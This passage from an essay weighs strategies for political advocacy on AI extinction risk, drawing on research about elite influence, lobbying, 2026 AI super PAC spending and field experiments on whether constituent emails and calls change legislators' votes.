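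The political argument for starting with familiar harms does not depend on the psychology. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026; "normies" is slang for people outside a subculture), Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that AI safety would never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with groups that have power of their own. He argued that Congress will legislate on AI in some form and that the groups that take part will shape the result. John Sherman, who leads two organisations that warn the public about AI, said that extinction was his own main concern but that campaigners had to take "side roads to get to the destination".

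Transformer described an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, and a company is building a data centre behind the local school. One child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another is thinking of leaving college to work in construction. The driver may know several families like that. Sherman wanted ordinary people to talk to their own communities in language they already use. Election research since the 1940s has found that voters listen to trusted people around them, so whichever danger the driver mentions first, she has an advantage over a professional campaigner.

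A technology entrepreneur new to the field argued in a 2026 essay that turnout already showed which subjects move people. About 300 people came to PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and the project collapsed. By the essay's count, over 800 local groups in 49 states were opposing data centres. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest. Residents near a proposed data centre also have a specific local project to oppose and a council that can refuse permission.

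Concern about a harm does not always lead to political action. Messages about jobs scored best in Trippenbach and colleagues' tests, yet people in their focus groups rarely connected their own job worries to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Is it honest to lead with a lesser worry?

Suppose the driver fears extinction most but asks a neighbour to sign a petition about chatbots and children. Soares would say she risks wasting the conversation, confusing the neighbour about what matters, and sounding as if she is hiding something. She might also lose the support of someone who shares her main fear but dislikes the smaller proposal.

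Whether she has been dishonest depends on what she believes and what she conceals. If she worries about both dangers and starts with chatbots because the neighbour has a teenager, she is doing what people do in any considerate conversation. Sherman talks about children and data centres too, but he is open about his main concern. It would be different if she campaigned against a data centre's water use only to slow AI down and didn't care about the water. One test is whether the neighbour would feel tricked if they later learned her real reason.

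Before ControlAI made extinction risk its focus at the end of 2024, it campaigned against deepfakes. A critic commenting on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community* called that campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI. ControlAI maintains that the campaign was sincere and that deepfakes deserve legislation. Outsiders can't see a group's motives, so one that moves between issues will attract suspicion even if it is sincere.

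Candid speakers also have to avoid claiming more than they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% cannot honestly tell a neighbour that AI will kill everyone. One commenter who held roughly that view would not simply say that AI development should stop, because some ways of stopping it might make things worse. Someone in that position can still say that a 25% chance is unacceptable and explain what they would and would not support.

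### From power bills to superintelligence

A coalition can be honest and still fail to reduce the danger its founders care about most. People who oppose a data centre want lower electricity bills, clean water and quiet, and testing AI models before release would give them none of these. Many of them would be satisfied if the developer paid for its own power or built in another county. ControlAI refuses to support moratoriums on data centres because they do not address the extinction risk from superintelligence.

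Child safety overlaps more with what the driver wants. The testing, audits and liability rules that Trippenbach and colleagues hope for would create staff, legal powers and habits that a government could later apply to more dangerous systems. They think environmental politics developed this way, as separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into one lasting agenda. Miotti and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, because they believe the environmental movement welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature and ended up opposing nuclear power, which could have helped with climate change. Both accounts are partly true, since the movement won clean air laws and also fought a low-carbon source of electricity.

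The entrepreneur's essay offered Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Public anger over the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, helped lead to a law with duties for many kinds of platform, and ministers have since extended it. But the Act expanded from one online harm to others, and the step from a chatbot that manipulates a child to a system that no government can control is larger. The safeguards for the two may have little in common, even if both are called "testing".

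Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator whom Transformer interviewed, expects that a movement that takes up everyone's complaints will drop the issue of extinction when it negotiates. He also fears that a badly run popular movement would squander experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* adds that rules passed for other reasons could make later rules against extinction harder to win. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes a similar change in the term "AI safety", which people worried about extinction first used for their cause and groups with smaller concerns then adopted.

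Members of a broad coalition may not change their minds about extinction. One reader who replied to the entrepreneur considered the extinction risk massively overblown and would refuse to join a movement devoted to it, but would join one about harms that are visible now. A broad coalition would get this reader's signature and vote on chatbots, but probably not on limits to superintelligence.

A PauseAI organiser described trying to recruit people through their other concerns about AI, expecting them to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. The administrators of a Facebook group of about 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright did little better. The organiser now wants every campaign to put extinction first, including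 protests about narrower matters such as a company's broken safety promise. This was one organisation's attempt, mostly with artists, who may have seen no reason to join a group with a different purpose. But the people who expect concern to spread from one AI issue to another have not produced recruitment records showing that it does.

### What each side should expect to see

If the plain speakers are right, people who hear about extinction should bring it up unprompted months later and ask their representatives specifically for limits on superintelligence. The share who act should not fall much as campaigns reach people with no prior interest in AI. Politicians who agree in private should start saying so publicly as they see colleagues do it. It would be strong evidence against the plain speakers' view if ControlAI got its two million subscribers and hardly any wrote to Congress, or if people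 remembered the warning but still voted only on everyday concerns such as grocery prices.

If the coalition builders are right, support should spread from one issue to another. Parents who joined a campaign about chatbots should later be more willing to support testing for the most powerful models than similar parents who never joined. Laws passed to protect children should contain audits or powers that regulators later use against larger dangers. If the campaigns instead produce a string of age limits and parents then lose interest, that would be evidence against the coalition builders' view.

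A general rise in unease about AI would fit both predictions, and so would a packed public meeting about a data centre. Asking the people at the meeting what else they wanted the government to do could help distinguish between the predictions.

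## The case that organised money and elites decide, whatever individuals say

Sceptics think governments respond mostly to companies and wealthy people. They doubt the assumption, shared by people who brief officials and people who rouse the public, that a government will respond once enough citizens speak up. In their view, even if the bus driver in Dayton persuaded all her neighbours, the law she wants on testing AI systems would still depend on what companies and wealthy people wanted.

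### Whose wishes become policy

The best-known evidence for this view comes from the United States. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, in which pollsters asked the public whether they favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. Researchers searched news reports and government records to see whether each change happened within four years.

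For each question, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whose households earned about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. The better-off group stood in for the truly rich, whom ordinary polls rarely reach. They also scored the position of interest groups, using *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies and ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying:

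alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

Here F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, and a group with a mild preference counts as half. The logarithm makes each extra group matter less than the one before. With no opponents, the first supporting group raises the score by 0.69, and the eleventh raises it by 0.09.

Each of the three measures, taken alone, predicted what the government did. But average and affluent citizens mostly want the same things (the correlation between their views was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so when both want a change and get it, nobody can tell whose wishes counted. Gilens and Page therefore put all three measures into one statistical model, which estimates what each adds when the others stay fixed. The coefficient for average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the affluent fell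 only from 0.81 to 0.76, and the one for interest groups from 0.59 to 0.56.

A policy change had an 18% chance of being adopted when one in five affluent people supported it, and a 45% chance when four in five did. The chance was 16% when interest groups strongly opposed a change and 47% when they strongly supported it. It stayed near 30% whether hardly any or nearly all average citizens were in favour.

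Gilens and Page also tested whether people can influence policy by joining organisations. They found that business groups had substantial influence, while mass-membership groups had little or none.

However, their model explained only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes. The study also measured what people told pollsters, not whether they tried to influence policy, so it can't show what would have happened if those people had written to Congress.

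### How often the rich and the rest disagree

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness* (Elkjær and Klitgaard, 2021) reviews the research that followed. One group of critics, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalysed Gilens's data and found that the middle class and the affluent took opposite sides on only about one question in ten. On those questions, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%.

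That can still be consistent with a coefficient near zero, because counting winners treats 51% support the same as 90% support, whereas Gilens and Page's model uses the size of the majority. Average citizens could also win often without having any influence, because they agree with people who do. Gilens called representation of this kind a "pale, counterfeit, simulacrum of democracy". The driver may care less about that, because if affluent Americans also want AI systems tested, she could get her law without having influenced the decision.

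A more technical criticism is that polls probably measure better-off people's views more accurately, because these people tend to know more about politics. When two groups' views are closely correlated, a model's estimates will tend to show more influence for the group whose views are measured more accurately, even if both have equal influence. Gilens rejected a related criticism as misplaced, and the debate continues.

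Elkjær and Klitgaard collected 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. In about 60% of the comparisons between the rich and the middle class, political outcomes followed the rich more closely, and in about 10% they followed the middle class more closely. The rest were roughly equal or unclear. The most extreme finding, that outcomes follow the rich and go against the poor, depended heavily on method. Models that included several income groups at once had a 59% chance of producing it, compared with 8% for models that took each group separately. Even the separate models usually put the rich ahead, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

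The gap was no smaller in Europe, where elections depend less on private money, so campaign donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Elkjær's own work suggests that part of the gap arises because affluent people are better informed and may favour policies that governments were going to adopt anyway.

### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business tends to win when few voters are paying attention, an explanation that does not rely on donations. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared French, German, Japanese and Dutch rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another whose managers oppose the sale. These rules affect jobs and whole industries, but few voters follow them, so party leaders gained nothing by mastering the subject. They deferred to managers, who understood it, had staff to lobby on it and often sat on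 the committees that drafted the rules. Managers usually got the rules they wanted.

Culpepper argues that this advantage shrinks when the public starts paying attention. A politician who might lose votes over an issue has a reason to learn about it and take a side publicly, and deferring to an industry becomes politically risky. Schattschneider, whom Gilens and Page cite, also argued decades earlier that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when few people are watching.

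This puts an amateur who lobbies in private at a disadvantage, because a company that wants the opposite can visit the same lawmaker every week with an expert and a draft amendment. If Culpepper is right, the driver would do better to get her neighbours to ask candidates about AI. This objection applies less to a professional who briefs lawmakers full-time, particularly on a subject so new that companies haven't yet sent anyone.

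Much of a law's effect also depends on technical details that officials settle later, when fewer people are watching. Voters may get the bill they wanted in name, while companies shape its definitions and exemptions.

The statistical evidence for quiet politics is mixed. If the rich had more influence when the public wasn't paying attention, they should have a bigger advantage on specific, technical policies than on the general direction of government. Elkjær and Klitgaard found no significant difference. This is a rough test, since a specific policy can be famous, and wealthy individuals and companies often want different things. Gilens and Page's data also cast doubt on whether publicity is enough to give average citizens influence. Pollsters ask about subjects they think people have heard of, so the policies in the data were relatively visible, and average citizens still seemed to lack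 influence over them.

### Lobbyists, and what they get for the money

Baumgartner, Berry and three colleagues followed 98 issues on which interest groups were lobbying in Washington, and found that the side with more resources was only slightly more likely to get what it wanted (*Lobbying and Policy Change*, 2009). They added up each side's campaign donations, lobbying budget, membership and other resources. Rich and poor organisations were often on the same side, and on most issues nothing changed at all over four years.

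The researchers doubted that this made money harmless. Existing policy reflects earlier victories by powerful groups, so those groups can win by keeping things as they are. Lobbyists also choose the issues, so a problem that affects only people who can't afford a lobbyist may never become one of the 98 issues.

A bias towards existing policy hurts the driver, because the United States has no federal law requiring the tests she wants. It can also hurt the industry. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Republicans in Congress had repeatedly tried and failed to override state AI laws. Someone with little money may have a better chance of defending a state law than of passing a national one.

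Corporate clients far outnumber others in federal lobbying on AI. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal disclosure forms for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 people who lobbied on these subjects in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Because one lobbyist may serve several clients, they also counted pairs of lobbyist and client. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of these pairs, and unions, universities, advocacy organisations and other non-corporate clients for 1,094.

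These figures overstate the opposition the driver faces. They include a hospital company's lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year, and many corporate clients may have no view on testing the most powerful systems. Tanglis and O'Grady concluded that the lobbying had "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists can't establish that. Professional lobbyists can, however, shift their attention to whichever part of government is making the decision. Bloomberg Law's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going* (March 2026) reported that AI lobbyists who had concentrated on the White House for more than a year were turning to Congress.

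In Britain, the imbalance is greatest in the part of government that writes bills. lgonza counted 314 AI-related meetings between late 2024 and the end of 2025 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. Industry participants outnumbered all others in those meetings by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind alone attended 37, while all non-industry participants together accounted for 28. lgonza acknowledged that ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they may regulate. The tally also leaves out backbenchers, whose meetings are not public.

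### The 2026 elections

American companies and executives also spent openly on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national framework that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so some of the industry's money supported regulation.

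They copied a method from cryptocurrency companies. After the crypto super PAC Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major bill that the industry wanted. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that one of Leading the Future's two leaders was also a spokesman for Fairshake. A super PAC doesn't need to defeat many people for this to work, because other politicians may keep quiet if it ruins one critic's career.

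Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores, a New York state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Groups that favour regulation spent between $15 million and $19 million supporting him, depending on which groups one includes. On 23 June 2026 he lost to Micah Lasher by about four percentage points, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

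The side with more AI money lost, which makes the result hard to read as proof that money wins. Lasher was also the favourite and the retiring congressman's chosen successor. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million on his behalf. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios, in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks began and that the backlash had lifted him. Calvin supports AI regulation, which gives him a motive to believe this, and there is no way to know how Bores would have done without the advertisements.

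The result changed little for AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that he pledged to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. On election night he told the companies that he wouldn't take direction from either of them.

The industry had done better over the text of the RAISE Act. CNBC reported that Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and change the penalties before she signed it, and that Leading the Future then supported the final law. Transformer had reported that Hochul was considering a weaker version shortly after the first advertisements against Bores appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the advertisements influenced her. Still, Culpepper would expect companies to do well in this kind of negotiation over reporting duties, which few of the voters who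 saw the advertisements would have followed.

Both networks boasted high success rates in the primaries. By early July, Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 26 primaries. But a super PAC can raise its success rate by giving to candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, for example, claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

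As public anger about data centres and jobs grew, the AI networks mostly avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest effort in such a race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent more than $4 million backing the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In the driver's state, crypto companies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won too. By the morning after the election, the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

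These results can't all be credited to voters' dislike of technology companies. Democrats won sweeping victories that night, and most of the losing candidates in these races were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Some of them had money from the camp that wants more regulation. The local ballots are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself. Stan reported that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but they were voting on what a company could build near them, not on how it should test a model.

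The elections weaken the claim that money can buy any result. A sceptic can still argue more narrowly that money has the most influence on issues voters aren't following.

### Why not leave it to somebody else?

Even if citizens as a group can change government policy, each of them has a reason to do nothing. The economist Mancur Olson set out this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a testing law would cost five AI companies $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million Americans. Its benefits would total $3 billion, six times its total cost of $500 million. But each company has $100 million at stake and only four others to coordinate with. A citizen who spends an evening campaigning for the law gives up time worth more to her than the $10 she would gain, and she gets the $10 anyway if other people do the work.

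Olson thought large groups would seldom organise unless members were forced to join or got something for themselves, such as a service or a discount. Gilens and Page add that officials who understand this may feel free to ignore much of the population. Olson's prediction is too strong, since people do march, write letters and vote, many because they care about strangers and some because they enjoy the company.

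As with Omid's phone call to a senator, the usual reply is that a small chance of a large effect can be worth taking. Suppose a senator's office gives more attention to AI each time another thousand letters arrive. The driver's letter has a one in a thousand chance of completing a thousand, and otherwise changes nothing. On average, she achieves a thousandth of what a thousand letters achieve, the same as if every letter had moved the office a little. On lgonza's figures for Britain, an email was worth at most about a thousandth of a parliamentarian's signature.

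The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that ignoring tiny chances is a mistake when enough people are affected. If a million people contributed equally to a campaign with a 1% chance of preventing a disaster that would kill eight billion people, each contributor's share would be 80 lives on average, which is more than most people can expect to save in any other way.

Critics object that reasoning like this can justify anything. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. However unlikely you think the threat is, the stranger can name a number large enough to make handing it over look sensible. The driver's opponents could use the same arithmetic. Someone who believes slowing AI would let a hostile country dominate the world can multiply a small chance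 by billions of lives and conclude they must campaign against her.

The mugger's probability is made up, whereas a letter's chance of swaying an office depends on things researchers can count, so the reply is fairly strong for the early links of the driver's chain. It is much weaker for the last link, from a parliamentary signature to a catastrophe that doesn't happen, because there are no past cases on record from which to estimate the 1%, and multiplying by eight billion multiplies any error in that guess.

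The driver also can't assume that somebody else will write. An office may already have ten thousand letters on a popular cause, where one more will hardly register, but only three on a neglected risk. A fourth would be a noticeable increase if the staff read each letter, but would make no difference if they wait for a thousand before responding.

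## Do messages from constituents change votes?

Researchers have run field experiments in two American state legislatures, and in both, a few messages from constituents appeared to shift a good many votes. Such experiments are a better guide to the effect of one more letter about a neglected risk than staffers' accounts of how their offices handle mail.

### Emails in New Hampshire, phone calls in Michigan

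Daniel Bergan, a public opinion researcher at Michigan State University, ran the earlier trial with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire, and published the results in 2009. He randomly assigned 120 of the state's more than 400 legislators either to receive emails from the coalition's supporters or to a control group (Magee 2020, *Experiments in Advocacy*). According to Bergan (2023, *Ask the expert*), the emails increased support on critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

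The legislators received about three emails each, but a member of New Hampshire's lower house represents only about 3,000 people. The same number of emails per constituent would be about 760 in a congressional district.

With a sample of only 120 legislators, chance could have changed the result a lot. If Bergan split the sample evenly, and about half the legislators would have voted yes anyway, the true effect could plausibly lie between 2 and 38 points. Small experiments that find no effect also attract less attention, so the ones people cite tend to be those in which chance made the effect look larger. The real effect was probably positive, but 20 points may well be too high.

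The Michigan trial, which Bergan ran with his colleague Rick Cole, used phone calls. In 2011 a coalition was campaigning for a law requiring every school district to adopt an anti-bullying policy. Bergan and Cole randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to a control group or to groups that would get 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm rang people in the chosen districts and told them about Matt Epling, a Michigan teenager who killed himself after older students assaulted him. It then asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote yes, and put those who agreed through to the legislator's office.

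Bergan reported that legislators in the groups assigned calls were 11 to 12 points more likely to support the bill. The callers had heard about the bill only a minute earlier, and they only had to give their names and ask for a yes vote. This supports Omid's bet that an inelegant call to a senator can still count because it shows that a voter cares.

The results fit less well with Omid's picture of an aide adding each call to a tally. Legislators assigned 65 calls were no more likely to vote yes than those assigned 22, and if anything slightly less likely. Bergan suggested that state legislators seldom hear from constituents on most issues, so they may learn what they need to know from a handful of calls. That is plausible, but the experiment was too small to settle it. If the four groups were the same size, each had 37 legislators. With four in five voting yes, two groups that small could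 easily differ by nine percentage points by chance, enough to hide a sizeable benefit from the extra calls.

The Michigan study did not test the effect of just one call or five. The New Hampshire emails are the closest evidence on numbers that small, and they suggest that an office in a small state will respond to fewer than a thousand letters.

Bergan and Cole also tested whether the calls worked better on some kinds of legislator than others. They examined ten characteristics, including party, gender, ideology and the closeness of the last election. Only party seemed to matter, and that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is reasonable because, even if none of the characteristics mattered, ten independent tests would produce at least one apparent finding about 40% of the time.

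### Telling legislators what their districts think

A phone call shows a legislator the view of one constituent, who may not be typical of the district. A survey of the district gives better information, and researchers have tested whether showing legislators the results also changes their votes.

Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in the summer of 2008. They then gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to follow public opinion more closely than they do, and can when they have solid information.

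The size of the effect is uncertain. Legislators talk to each other, so some in the control group may have learned what the surveys showed, which would make the two groups look more alike than they should. Alexander Coppock, a political scientist at Yale, tried to correct for this in 2014 and concluded that the total effect was almost twice the original estimate. But his code mistakenly treated all legislators as equally close in ideology, and he withdrew the conclusion in *Information Spillovers* (2017). In his corrected analysis, the best estimate was that receiving the survey made a legislator 25 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, with a range from 62.5 points less likely to 17.5 points more likely. The experiment was too small to show whether information had spread between legislators.

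The direction of that estimate matters to campaigners because a survey can reduce legislators' support for a bill where voters are lukewarm. If the bus driver in Dayton paid for an honest poll of her district and it showed that her neighbours barely cared about testing AI systems, her representative would have more reason to ignore her than before.

Legislators may also not look at information about their constituents' views. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to use a website showing what their constituents thought about issues such as abortion, the minimum wage and background checks for gun buyers. Despite repeated emails and phone calls, only 11% of the legislators looked at the data. In a second experiment, 2.3% did.

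Legislators who looked at the polling data did not become measurably better at judging their constituents' opinions. Kalla and Porter compared legislators who saw figures for their own district with others who saw only figures for their region of the country, which should have been little help. In the first experiment, both groups misjudged their constituents' support for a policy by an average of 16 to 18 points, about the same as on issues where they had seen no data. Only about one in five of those who opened the website then answered the follow-up survey, so this result rests on a few dozen people and is weaker than the finding that many legislators chose not to look.

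New Mexico's legislators received a new survey about a decision they were about to make, while Kalla and Porter offered figures on well-known disputes in which most legislators had taken sides long ago. This difference suggests that information about voters works best when it concerns a specific vote and reaches legislators before they have taken a position, though the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

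### Fear of losing, or wanting to know?

Bergan and Cole found no sign that the Michigan calls worked better in closely fought districts, although their sample could have missed a difference. The calls should have worked best there if they worked because politicians fear losing the next election, which is a common explanation for why politicians listen to voters.

Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums, which avoids having to guess from polls what a district wants. He found no reliable link between how often legislators voted as their constituents did and electoral competition, term limits or media attention. Legislators voted with their constituents mostly when the two shared an ideology. Laws that reach a referendum are unusual, and Matsusaka did not study messages, but his findings suggest that a constituent's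 phone call is less likely to change a legislator's vote by making them fear losing the next election.

If a call works by telling legislators something they want to know, it should matter most when they have no settled view. That is encouraging for people who write about asteroid detection or laboratory safety, since few politicians are committed to opposing either. A message is less likely to change a vote that a member has already decided on ideological grounds, and in those cases electing someone else would probably do more than writing to the incumbent.

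### Which messages an office takes seriously

Officials tend to think less of constituents who disagree with them. Bergan describes surveys in which the political scientists Daniel Butler and Adam Dynes asked state and local policymakers to assess an imaginary letter about a controversial policy. Policymakers rated the writer as less knowledgeable when the letter contradicted their view. If officials dismiss opposing letters as ignorant, those letters will do little to correct their idea of what voters want.

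Bergan and two colleagues tested a remedy on elected local officials, who read an email for or against raising the minimum wage. In some versions the writer claimed to have read a lot about the subject, and in others the writer summarised and cited a study. Officials who disagreed with the writer gave lower ratings on every measure, including sincerity and how well the writer represented the community. Citing a study made officials more likely to think the writer understood the issue. It worked better than claiming to have read about the subject and had no apparent drawbacks. The study measured opinions of an imaginary writer, not votes, but adding a citation takes the driver very little extra time.

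Who sends a message can also affect whether it gets an answer. Magee summarises an experiment in which Butler and David Broockman emailed 4,859 state legislators asking for help with registering to vote. Legislators answered most of the emails, but they replied more often to those signed Jake Mueller (60.5%) than to those signed DeShawn Jackson (55.3%).

The number of messages a legislator receives is a weaker signal of public concern than it used to be. When people had to post letters, a thousand letters showed that a thousand people cared enough to make the effort. An organisation can now generate another email with almost no effort. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, based on a survey of state legislators, found that the number of messages had no effect on their responsiveness on prominent issues and a negative effect on less prominent ones.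 The proposed explanation is that legislators now judge a message mainly by whether they trust its source.

That finding is a problem for campaigns about neglected risks, which are by definition not prominent. A sudden flood of identical emails about asteroids may look more manufactured than three emails that people clearly wrote themselves. However, legislators' survey answers are weaker evidence than their votes, and the New Hampshire emails seem to have worked even though many were probably form letters.

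In a survey published in 2011 by the Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, senior staffers said they gave the most weight to visits in person, followed by individually written messages, then lobbyists, then form letters. Michael Dickens reviewed the survey in his essay *Writing Your Representatives*. Most staffers said form letters had at least some influence. They gave similar weight to post, email and phone calls, though calls came last.

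Such a survey suffers from social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. The bias should be strongest in the claim that a voter's email has more influence than a lobbyist, because a staffer can hardly tell a pollster that the office ignores voters and listens to lobbyists. Lobbyists told Dickens that policymakers listen more to them than to voters, but they have their own reasons for saying so. The bias should have less effect on comparisons where neither answer is more flattering. No staffer looks better for preferring letters to emails, so the finding that the two count about equally is fairly believable.

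### What changes in Congress

The New Hampshire and Michigan campaigns had several advantages. The legislation was already drafted and on the agenda, so each message could ask for a yes vote and each legislator had to give an answer. Few other people were calling. In Michigan, the organisation running the campaign did little else to promote the bill, and although at least one conservative Christian group opposed it, nobody appears to have organised calls against it. The parties had no firm positions on the bill. Bergan warned that calls would presumably have less effect on more publicised and divisive issues.

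Members of Congress get far more messages. Dickens found an estimate that a typical office received 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week in 2013, and thinks the figure may now be about 3,000. Twenty-two calls over two weeks would be about 1% of an office's contacts at the 2013 rate and less than half a percent at 3,000 a week. Congressional leaders also press members harder on how to vote, and organised groups on both sides can generate their own calls.

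*Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?* describes a large experiment in a national legislature, which tested how 335 members of the Canadian Parliament responded to emails from their constituents. The researchers classified 18,776 tweets and found no overall increase in pro-climate tweets from members who had received the emails. This is disappointing for campaigners, because a tweet takes less effort than a vote and a member can usually post one without defying party whips. But Canadian politicians had been arguing about climate change for decades, and most already had something to say about it. The result is a good guide to how emails work on a famous issue, but a poorer one for a danger that a member has never considered.

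Different catastrophic risks probably fall in different places on this scale. A bill to pay for better asteroid surveys would resemble the Michigan bill in most respects. AI bills resembled it more in 2023 than they do now, because companies and their opponents have since then spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. But voters still rank AI low as an issue, and many members of Congress may receive few personal letters about the danger of losing control of it.

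A more basic difficulty is that the driver has no bill to ask her representative to vote for. She can ask the representative to introduce legislation, cosponsor somebody else's, question a minister or official, or take the danger seriously. All of these require more initiative than voting yes, and neither state experiment measured any of them. Dickens pointed out that the form letter on ControlAI's website raised concern about extinction from AI without naming a particular bill. The two successful trials provide very little evidence about whether letters like that work.

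### When thirteen votes matter

Even a message that changes votes may not change the law. Michigan's lower house has 110 seats, so a bill needs 56 votes to pass. A shift of 12 percentage points would change about 13 votes.

Suppose a bill needs 56 votes to pass and calls from constituents add 13. The calls change the outcome only if the bill would otherwise have between 43 and 55 votes. A bill with 48 would rise to 61 and pass, but one with 35 would still fail, and one with 80 would pass without the calls. The anti-bullying bill passed both chambers comfortably, so the calls there almost certainly enlarged a majority rather than creating one.

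The 12 points also may not carry over to a close vote, because calls in favour of a bill can gain votes only from members who would otherwise not have supported it. If 85 of the 110 members already support a bill, gaining 13 votes means winning over about half of the remaining 25, some of whom may not care much. If 48 support it, 13 is about a fifth of the remaining 62, but these may include the leadership of an entire party. The Michigan results don't show how many of these members a phone call would persuade. Close votes are also when opponents organise their own callers.

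The same 12-point shift in the US House of Representatives would change 52 votes, enough to reverse most of its closest decisions. Such a large effect from so few calls is a reason to doubt that the result would hold in Congress. Interest groups have organised calls to Congress for decades, and they would have noticed if 22 calls per member reliably moved votes by 12 points.

### How many messages for one changed outcome?

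Dickens used the experiments to model how many messages it takes to change the outcome of one vote. For the Michigan legislature, his median estimate is 17,000, meaning that he thinks the true number is as likely to be higher as lower. For Congress, it is 2.2 million. He is 90% confident that the Michigan figure lies between 6,200 and 130,000, and the one for Congress between 810,000 and 17 million.

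The calculation can be written as

p = (s ÷ N) × c

where p is the chance that one message changes the outcome. Here s is how many percentage points one message adds to the chance that the legislator who receives it votes yes, N is the number of legislators, and c is the chance that a one-point shift in the whole legislature's vote changes the result. (Dickens's verbal summary multiplies by the number of legislators. Division is needed if s describes the effect on a single legislator, since a message to one member out of 148 moves the total by only a 148th as much.)

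The Michigan trial can be used to estimate roughly how many calls it takes to change one outcome. If 22 calls add 12 points, each adds about 0.55 points. Divided among 148 legislators, that is 0.0037 points of the total vote, so shifting the total by one point takes about 270 calls. If a one-point shift would change the result of 1.6% of votes, changing one outcome takes about 17,000 calls. Dickens used somewhat different inputs. To be cautious, he assumed smaller effects than the experiments had found, and he estimated from congressional records how often a small shift would have reversed a result.

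Each step contains an assumption that could be wrong. Dickens treated every message as equally valuable, although in Michigan the extra calls made no visible difference. He also attributed the 12-point effect to 22 calls, but it is an average over all three groups. If the groups were equally large, the average number of calls assigned was 40. Close votes may be more or less common in state legislatures than in Congress. A bill usually has to pass two chambers, so changing the result in one may not be enough.

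To get from Michigan to Congress, Dickens multiplied by the ratio of the whole country's population to a medium-sized state's. This has some logic, because a member of the US House represents about eight times as many people as a member of the Michigan House, so it might take eight times as many letters to stand out. Congress also has three to four times as many members to reach, and multiplying the two factors gives roughly the population ratio. He then doubled the result because Congress is more prominent and probably gets more messages per person.

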